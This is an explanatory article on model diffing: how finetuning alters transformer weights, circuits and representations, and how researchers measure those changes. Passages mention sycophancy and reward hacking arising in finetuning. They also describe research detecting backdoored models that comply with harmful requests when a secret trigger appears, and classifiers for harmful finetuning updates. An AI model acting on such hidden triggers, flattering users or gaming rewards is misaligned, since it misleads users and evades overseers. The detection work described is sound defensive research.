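# How finetuning changes the circuits and representations of transformers, and how those changes are found

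## What can change inside a transformer during finetuning

Finetuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model learns this during pretraining, a much longer phase in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train the base model on conversations, human preferences or problems with checkable answers, usually in several stages together called post-training, to produce the assistant or reasoning model that people use. Finetuning clearly changes the model's behaviour, but its effect on the model's internal computation is much less clear. The new behaviour might depend on new mechanisms, or on mechanisms from pretraining that the model now uses more, less or in other situations.

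Researchers call the study of these internal differences model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers which lines of code have changed. The term goes back to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), which gives Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team. The team wanted a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, and Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use it to track how a model changes during training. The term spread after *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) applied a new kind of feature dictionary, the crosscoder, to two models at once.

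One reason to study what finetuning changes is safety. Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) often emerge in finetuning, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* asks whether model diffing could have caught an absurdly sycophantic update that OpenAI released. The paper acknowledges that base models probably show such behaviours too, so finetuning may only change how often they occur and what triggers them. It also expects diffing to be easier than reverse-engineering a whole model, since finetuning uses far less compute than pretraining and aims at narrower changes. But the changes may not be small. One simple diffing technique found nothing interpretable when applied to Google's Gemma 2 2B, and one explanation the paper offers is that the base and chat models differ too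 much.

Behavioural changes can also be found by comparing two models' outputs, without examining their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) object that standard evaluations test only what their designers thought of. They found that a language model describing differences between two models' outputs did about as well as a method that uses internal features, and typically found more abstract differences. Internal analysis is therefore not necessarily better for listing changed behaviours, and its distinctive use is to explain where a change comes from.

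### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to what was there before. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

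$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which for a fixed input amounts roughly to a rescaling.) Unrolled over all layers, the final stream is the original token embedding plus the output of every component along the way. Information that one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

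Attention modules move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head has four weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j .$$

The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, set the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine how much position $i$ draws on each earlier position $j$. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies from those positions and in which direction it adds the copy to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment on small attention-only models to show that these two jobs separate cleanly. If you run the model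 once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

The MLP processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that lets the MLP build features a weighted copy could not produce. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. Logits are also the simplest place to compare two models. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that ranks tokens by how their logits differ between the base and the finetuned model.

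Components matter mostly in combination. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. The best-known circuit continues repeated text, so after "A B C A B" it predicts "C". A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding "C" also contains information about "B". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, matches the current "B" to that information, attends to "C" and raises the logit for "C". The induction head can find "C" only because its keys include what the earlier head copied. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and an earlier head can affect a later head's queries or values in the same way. Any change to the earlier head therefore reaches the later one, even if the later head's own weights stay the same.

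### How finetuning moves the weights

Supervised finetuning trains the model on example prompts with good responses, raising the probability of each response token given the tokens before it. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is smaller and more carefully selected.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It minimises

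$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is here the logistic function, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference copy, usually the model at the start of the stage, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the objective ties the two together.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes those that pass more likely. No one has to supply example solutions. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs can be the teacher's text or its probabilities for every possible next token.

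Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weight changes are possible, and it works with any of the objectives above. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a difference $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Why a base model and its finetuned version line up

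The residual stream has no preferred axes. For any rotation $R$, we can replace every stream vector $h$ with $Rh$, rotate each matrix that writes to the stream, and counter-rotate each matrix that reads from it. The rotations cancel, so the model's behaviour does not change, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The order of heads within a layer and of neurons within an MLP is also arbitrary.

There is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to develop the same axes or order their components the same way. It therefore makes no sense to ask what the seventh head of layer 12 in one "became" in the other, or to insert a vector from one directly into the other. Researchers can still compare such models once they establish a correspondence, for instance by looking for heads with the same function in both, or by using overall measures of representational similarity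 that ignore rotation.

A finetuned model starts from the base model's weights and so inherits its axes and its ordering. The training objective doesn't guarantee that these stay the same, so whether they do has to be tested. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports an experiment that replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B one after another with those of the chat version. Behaviour shifted smoothly, whereas the hybrids should have produced garbage if the two versions had drifted into different coordinates. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions in the base model's blunt manner. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid named OpenAI's ChatGPT in the early stages and gave the right answer only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. This is an informal result on one small model, and it shows that the layers remain compatible, which is weaker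 than showing that each direction has kept its meaning.

Experiments reviewed by Barez and colleagues support the same conclusion. Researchers restarted training several times from one checkpoint, each time with different random noise. Runs restarted from an early checkpoint could end in quite different solutions, while runs restarted from a later one tended to reach solutions joined by a straight path in weight space along which the loss stays low. Finetuning is like restarting from a very late checkpoint, but it also switches to new data or a new objective, which those experiments did not do.

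### The kinds of change

Once components and directions have counterparts, there is a limited number of things that can happen to them.

| Unit | Change | What happens | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Gains or loses strength | The head or MLP makes a larger or smaller contribution of the same sort | Different input |
| Component | Receives different input | Its own weights stay as they were, but earlier layers feed it something else | A change of strength or of job |
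| Component | Does a new job | It responds to, or writes, a different property | Different input |
| Component | Is joined by others | Further components now contribute to the same behaviour | A loss of strength in the original ones |
| Direction | Persists | The same vector still stands for the same property | A vector that persists but has a new effect downstream |
| Direction | Rotates | The property remains but lies along a different vector | A new direction |
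| Direction | Newly appears | The model represents a property that the base model did not | Rotation, or a property the base model represents only rarely |

Induction heads can turn into heads that support a different form of learning from examples in the prompt, and the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Barez and colleagues cite both as findings about training in general, so these findings show that such changes are possible but not how common they are in finetuning.

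For the linear part of a component the first two rows of the table come apart neatly. If a component applies a matrix $W$ to its input $h$, and finetuning changes these by $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$, its output changes by

$$\Delta W\,h + W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,\Delta h .$$

The first term comes from the change in the component's own weights, the second from the change in its input, and the third arises only when both change. Inspecting only the weight difference does not reveal the second term.

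That term can be large. In an invented example, a head in layer 10 helps a model finish a sentence with the right name. Its effect is the amount it adds directly to the logit gap between the right name and a wrong one. In the base model, the head puts 0.3 of its attention on the earlier mention of the right name. Copying from there adds 2 logits to the gap per unit of attention, and the other positions add nothing, so the effect is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ logits. Suppose finetuning changes only the MLP in layer 6, so that at the last position it writes more of a direction that the head's query matrix reads. If this raises the head's pre-softmax attention score for the name by 1.25 and leaves the other scores unchanged, attention to the name rises from 0.3 to about 0.6. The effect doubles to $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ logits, even though the head's own four matrices are unchanged.

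The effect would also have doubled if the altered MLP had instead strengthened the signal in the residual stream at the name itself, giving the value matrix twice as much to copy. Attention would have stayed at 0.3, and the effect would again be $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. Distinguishing these cases from each other, or from one in which training enlarged $W_O$, requires intervention, because measuring the head's effect alone cannot separate them.

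### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching runs a model on an input $x$, overwrites the activations of some components $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With $M$ for a score such as the logit gap, the causal effect of $S$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

The reference values usually come from a second run on an altered input, such as the same sentence with another name. Ablation instead uses zeros or the component's average activation, which removes what the component contributed on that input. Cross-model patching uses values from the other model on the same input, which makes sense only because the two models' activation spaces share the same axes.

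In the invented case, zeroing the head reduces the gap by 0.6 logits in the base model and 1.2 in the finetuned one, if later layers do not react. Feeding the finetuned model the base model's output for the layer 6 MLP brings the head's effect back to 0.6, so the cause is upstream of the head. Inserting only the base model's attention pattern then distinguishes the two routes, because the effect falls to 0.6 if the queries changed and stays at 1.2 if the values did. Results from real models are harder to interpret because these models often have several redundant pathways to the same behaviour. A small ablation effect after finetuning may mean that the head no longer contributes to the behaviour, or that another component compensates when the head is removed.

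Steering acts on a direction instead of a component. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the residual stream,

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no behaviour}],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the difference of averages is one common way to find $v$. For questions about reuse the telling experiment crosses models. If a vector found in the finetuned model produces the behaviour when added to the base model, then the base model's later layers could already act on it before finetuning. Success proves causal influence and little more, since one vector may push on several features at once, and a vector that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

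### Sparse autoencoders

Steering presupposes that someone knows which behaviour to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches without that knowledge. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its direction. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. The dictionary is several times wider than the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, an eightfold expansion gives 18,432 latents. Training usually holds the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ to unit length, because otherwise the autoencoder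 could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match, with no gain in sparsity. The penalty also reduces the strength of latents that are clearly present. Some later variants avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest latents.

When each model has its own dictionary, a latent that appears only in the finetuned model's dictionary may not be something finetuning created. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing previous faults. Even if it appears only in that dictionary, the finetuned model may not use it, and the base model may still have a representation that could steer it towards confession. A direction that has only rotated during finetuning can also look like a new one.

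## The change in the weights: size, rank and sparsity

The most direct way to compare a base model with its finetuned version is to subtract the base weights from the finetuned weights, matrix by matrix. This requires no inputs and no dictionary. Each weight difference, ΔW, is a complete record of what finetuning did to that matrix, but millions of small numbers are hard to read. Researchers therefore summarise ΔW by its size, its singular value decomposition, and the share of its entries that are nonzero.

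### Size

The usual measure of an update's size is $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W\|_F$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the update was 1–13% of the size of the weights. In OLMo 2 1B, which has a public checkpoint for each stage of post-training, supervised finetuning accounted for almost all of the change (9.8%), while the later preference and reinforcement-learning stages each moved the weights by less than half a percent. Versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for code or mathematics had updates about as large as the weights themselves.

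These numbers are a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed, because two updates with the same size and singular values can have very different effects. Altaf started from the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 59.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The real post-training update, which produces the instruct model, raised this to 64.5%. A random update of the same size, added to every attention and MLP matrix, lowered it to 4–5%. A random update with exactly the real one's singular values, differing only in its directions, lowered it to 5.8%.

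The reason is that an update acts only through the activations it multiplies. If an update of norm $\delta$ is spread at random over a matrix with $n$ input dimensions, it changes the output for an activation $a$ by about $\delta\|a\|/\sqrt{n}$. If the update acts only on the direction of $a$, the output changes by $\delta\|a\|$. With $n = 4{,}096$, the second change is 64 times as large, so a small but well-aimed update can strongly affect the inputs it targets and have little effect on most others. Its effects can also add up over layers, and a modest shift in the logits is enough to change which token ranks highest. The rest of the response then continues from that token.

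### Rank

The singular value decomposition splits the update into simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each piece detects one input direction $v_i$ and writes one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The rank of the update is the number of nonzero strengths. If an update had only a few strong pieces, researchers might be able to inspect them one at a time.

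Whether real updates are low-rank depends on how you measure rank. For example, if an update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, counting every value above 1% of the largest gives a rank of 100, but the stable rank, $\|\Delta W\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$, is $(100+99)/100$, or about 2. Altaf found the same disagreement in real updates after supervised finetuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The count was 97% of the maximum, just below the 99.6% for pure noise, whereas the stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. Earlier reports that finetuning updates are "nearly full rank" are based on counts that include this tail.

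The overall shape of the spectrum is a poor guide to what the model learned. Altaf ran DPO on real preferences and again with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no net preference to learn. The first model picked the preferred answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the control did so in 51%, yet the stable ranks of their updates were almost equal (5.3% and 5.5%). The comparison used only one small model, and its preference learning was fairly weak. But the most concentrated update came from training on text with scrambled word order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentration marks a targeted change in ability.

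A weight difference can have a normal-looking stable rank even when it is computed from the wrong base model. The main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model turned out to be unrelated to the supervised checkpoint (the cosine between their weights was 0.00), so Altaf had to use a mid-training checkpoint as the base instead (cosine 0.995). The stable rank was 7.7% for the difference from the main release and 8.0% for the difference from the mid-training checkpoint.

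### Intruder dimensions

One can also decompose the full weight matrix, rather than ΔW alone, before and after finetuning and compare the singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that LoRA often produces "intruder dimensions", which are leading singular vectors of the finetuned matrix that have low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original. Full finetuning, which trains all the weights directly, did not produce them.

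A three-dimensional example shows how they arise. Let $W = \mathrm{diag}(4,2,1)$, whose singular vectors are the three axes, and add $s\,uu^\top$ with $u = (1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. This is a rank-one update that changes all nine entries by $s/3$. The sum is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its singular vectors are its eigenvectors. Its largest singular value $\lambda$ solves

$$\frac{1}{\lambda-4}+\frac{1}{\lambda-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda-1}=\frac{3}{s},$$

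and the three fractions on the left, scaled to unit length, are the entries of the new top singular vector. For small $s$, $\lambda$ lies just above 4 and the first fraction dwarfs the others, so the vector stays close to the first axis. For large $s$ the fractions become nearly equal and the vector turns towards $u$.

| $s$ | Size of update relative to $W$ | Top singular value | Best cosine with an old singular vector |
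|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 4.19 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 7.66 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.36 | 22.41 | 0.63 |

In three dimensions, a vector's highest cosine with any of the old vectors is at least $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58. In 4,096 dimensions the minimum is 1/64, so a vector can be almost perpendicular to every old one.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be before this happens. They write the finetuned matrix as $W + s\gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is LoRA's fixed scaling factor and $s = 1$ is the adapter as trained. The predicted critical strength is

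$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}, \qquad \bar\theta = D(z_0)^{-1/2},$$

$$D(z) = \varphi(z)\left[c\,\varphi(z)+\frac{1-c}{z}\right], \qquad \varphi(z)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the $p$ singular values of the base matrix $W$, $c$ is its shorter side divided by its longer one, and $z_0$ is a point just above $\sigma_1$. The threshold $\bar\theta$ therefore depends only on the base model. It is roughly the strength at which a randomly oriented rank-one addition produces a singular value outside the existing range. An adapter with a stronger leading piece crosses the threshold more easily.

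Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters by scaling each one up and down and recording the scale at which the first intruder appeared. They defined an intruder as one of the top ten singular vectors with no cosine above 0.5. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers, but giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold does equally well (83%), although that requires running the scans first. Better evidence for the formula is that it ranks layers correctly more often than not (a rank correlation of 0.66) and does well at separating layers that have intruders in the trained adapter from those that don't. Real intruders typically appeared at an update strength 1.2–1.5 times lower than predicted, so trained updates are not randomly oriented.

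Intruders matter because they are associated with forgetting. A Llama 3.1 8B adapter for mathematics had a median threshold of 1.74. At the trained strength, its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the text) was 7.2. This rose to 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity began to climb had a correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold. Full finetuning spreads its change over so many directions that, according to Xie and Alanwar, it stays far below the threshold in every layer.

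An intruder is a new singular vector, but not necessarily a new representation. When the old singular vectors span the whole space, any new one is a mixture of them, as $u$ is an equal mixture of the three axes above. The finetuned matrix may therefore be writing a combination that later layers could already use.

### How many weights move

Rank and sparsity are independent. The update $s\,uu^\top$ has rank one but changes every entry, while an update to only the three diagonal entries has full rank but leaves two-thirds of the matrix unchanged. Reinforcement learning seems to produce sparse, high-rank updates. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints before and after each training stage, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning,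 in which they include DPO and similar preference methods, left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised finetuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread about evenly over nearly all layers and matrices, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum rank.

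To find out whether the other weights matter, they noted which weights had changed by the end of a full run, then repeated the training from the starting model with all other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted models scored slightly higher on the test sets, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. Their final weights were also nearly the same as the full run's, with 94.0% agreeing for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. The frozen weights agree automatically, because they are exactly those that the full run had left unchanged. The test scores are therefore better evidence that this subset is enough, though they do not show that it is the only one that would have been.

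The contrast also depends more on the training text than on the objective. Supervised finetuning on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on text unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the model trains on text to which it already assigns high probability, as it usually does in reinforcement learning.

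### The dispute over rounding

Another explanation is that most of the changes occur during training but are too small for the number format to represent. Models usually run in bfloat16 (bf16), which keeps about eight significant binary digits of each weight. A change smaller than roughly $|w|/256$ disappears when the weight $w$ is rounded. Training programs typically keep a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and round it to bf16 before each pass through the model.

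*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stay the same. This is because the learning rate is small. A typical value is 0.000003, and the optimiser moves a weight by about that much per step. By the rule above, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap within a single run, where over 99.4% of the master weights changed at a step but fewer than 1% of their bf16 copies did. Many weights eventually cross a rounding boundary over a whole run, so the totals that Mukherjee and colleagues report are much higher than 1%.

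In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected the count of unchanged weights by using a test that amounts to exact equality. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is unreliable because the spacing between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight. On their set of models, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged and supervised finetuning left 0.6–18.8%, so the gap remained. But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for small updates to register. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared once the weights were stored in 32 bits.

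Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because it does not account for why the visible changes recur in the same places. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of a middle layer, the overlap between the changed positions of two runs (the positions they share divided by all positions that either changed) averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to the matrix's leading singular directions. The researchers then rotated or permuted parts of two layers without changing the model's function, and trained again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. They conclude that the base model's structure steers the updates and that low precision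 makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

The dispute changes little for the released model, because any new behaviour has to come from the weights that differ in bf16. But rounding undermines the inference that reinforcement learning needs to change only a small subnetwork. The updates lost to rounding seem to have been useful. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that models learn more slowly in bf16 than in a 16-bit format with finer steps, and that rounding up or down at random, which lets small updates through on average, closes the gap.

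Sparsity also does not make the changed weights easy to interpret. They are spread over the whole network, and which ones change depends partly on which were small to begin with, since small weights cross a rounding boundary most easily. More fundamentally, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it by $R$ turns the ΔW of a matrix that writes to it into $R\,\Delta W$, which has the same singular values but, in general, hardly any zero entries. The same finetuning would look dense in the rotated coordinates, so we cannot identify which features or computations changed from sparsity alone.

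### Supervised and reinforcement learning under LoRA

Singular values avoid this problem, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, used them to compare the two kinds of training on school and competition mathematics. They trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models and tracked the effective rank,

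$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \sigma_i^2 \Big/ \sum_j \sigma_j^2 ,$$

which is 1 when a single direction dominates and 16 when all are equally strong. Under reinforcement learning it fell during training at every learning rate they tried. Under supervised finetuning it also fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at intermediate ones it began to rise after about 25 steps. Those were also the rates that gave the best results, at least for the models that supervised finetuning improved.

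To find the cause, they changed one ingredient at a time. Replacing the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers did not change the supervised finetuning pattern. Then subtracting the average reward of all answers to the same prompt produced the reinforcement learning pattern. If three of four answers are correct, for instance, the subtraction gives each correct answer a weight of $+0.25$ and the wrong one $-0.75$, instead of 1 and 0. This largely cancels what the answers have in common and leaves the contrasts between them. Sampling fresh answers during training, the last step to full reinforcement learning, made little further difference. So training on the model's own text, which Mukherjee and colleagues found to matter most for sparsity, does not explain the difference in spectra.

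At low learning rates, the directions of the LoRA update also rotated faster under reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning rotates the leading singular vectors of the full matrix $W + \Delta W$ less than supervised finetuning does. A small update can rotate a lot during training with little effect on those vectors.

### Finding a behaviour in ΔW

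The measurements above describe an update as a whole. To link part of it to a behaviour, one can copy only that part into the base model:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W + M \odot \Delta W,$$

where $M$ contains a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is grafting, which Panigrahi and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. It differs from the retraining test of Mukherjee and colleagues, which lets the chosen weights learn new values. (A coarser version copies the weights of individual attention heads.) If a small graft transfers the behaviour, those changes are sufficient when everything else comes from the base model. The skill need not be stored in them, since they may only switch on something the base model could already do. And if the researcher finds $M$ by optimising performance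 on the task, the search is itself a form of training and may pick a combination that finetuning never relied on.

The singular vectors offer a way in that does not require choosing a task first. For an activation $a$, finetuning changes the output of a matrix by

$$\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i ,$$

so the leading $u_i$ are the directions in which the matrix's output can change most. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the top 20 from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix, which both write to the residual stream. They then run the finetuned model on ordinary text, record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction, and flag any later input that falls outside a range.

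Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The method flagged 93–100% of triggered inputs and fewer than 1% of normal ones, without access to the training data or any example of the trigger. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, where it detected 36–95% of questions about that topic. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, they traced some of the leading directions to emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, they could check these interpretations against the published finetuning data.

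But the directions with the largest singular values are not always the most important. In one of the backdoored models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts had only the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Surgery* that many components of trained LoRA updates contribute nothing to the task or harm it. Rescaling about 1,000 singular values without changing any directions improved accuracy on a test of common-sense questions by up to 4.4 points. Even random rescaling occasionally beat the original adapter.

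One can also classify an update without interpreting any of its directions. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares the query and value parts of an unknown ΔW with those of reference models, some trained to comply with harmful requests and others trained on harmless objectives, and scores how closely the update resembles the harmful kind. Like the singular vectors, this score can indicate what finetuning was for, but it does not show how the later layers turn the change into behaviour.

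## Finding the base model's circuit in the finetuned model

To learn how weight changes from finetuning alter a model's behaviour, researchers can map the circuit for one task in the base model and then look for it in the finetuned model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) set the pattern for this kind of study, using Meta's 2023 base model LLaMA-7B and three finetuned versions of it. These models are now old, but researchers still cite the study as evidence that finetuning reuses mechanisms the model learned in pretraining.

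### The entity-tracking circuit

The task is to track which object is in which box. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be correct 14% of the time. Because the list names each object before its box and the unfinished sentence names the box first, a model cannot answer by finding the longest matching piece of earlier text and copying what came next.

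LLaMA-7B answered 66% of the prompts correctly, and Vicuna, a version finetuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, answered 67%. Two versions finetuned on arithmetic each answered 82%. Goat was trained with LoRA, and Prakash and colleagues made FLoat by training all the weights on the same data. That data had no problems about boxes, so the researchers wanted to know whether the training had created a new circuit or improved an existing one.

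They mapped the circuit in LLaMA-7B with path patching, a method that Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, set out as a general way to test claims about where a behaviour is located. In ordinary activation patching, a replaced activation affects everything downstream. Path patching restricts the replacement to one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. Prakash and colleagues paired each prompt with a noise prompt that had random boxes, objects and question. They ran the model on both, sent the sender's activation from the noise run along the chosen path in the original run, and computed

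$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ and $p_{\text{patch}}$ are the probabilities of the right object before and after the patch. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the score is −0.75. A strongly negative score means that the path carries something the answer depends on.

The researchers used 300 prompts and worked backwards from the answer. The heads with the most negative scores on the direct path to the logits attended mainly to the correct object. The researchers then looked for the heads that most affected those heads, and repeated this step until they had four groups of heads.

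Structure readers act first, at the earlier mention of the queried box (the "F" in the list), where they collect information about that part of the list. Position detectors act at the "F" in the question, where they pick up this information through their values and represent the right object's position in the list. Position transmitters copy this position, rather than the object itself, to the last token. There, value fetchers use the position in their queries to attend to "apple" and copy it towards the logits.

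Path patching ranks heads but does not say how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 and then removed those that contributed little. Because heads in a group can stand in for one another, the researchers tested each head $v$ with a set $K$ of other heads from its group already removed from the circuit $C$:

$$\frac{F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))},$$

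where $F$ is accuracy. Heads that scored below 1% were dropped, which left 72. This number counts heads at particular token positions, so a head that works at two positions counts twice.

### Running the same heads in the finetuned models

To test whether the circuit survived finetuning, the researchers kept the same 72 heads active in each finetuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average. Only the list of heads came from the base model, so in Goat, for example, those heads had Goat's weights. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

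| Model | Finetuning data | Full model | 72-head circuit | Random circuits | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The random circuits had as many heads at each position as the real one. Their near-zero accuracy shows that the 72 heads are not an arbitrary selection, but any reasonable circuit would beat this baseline, because averaging out almost all of a model's important heads breaks the model.

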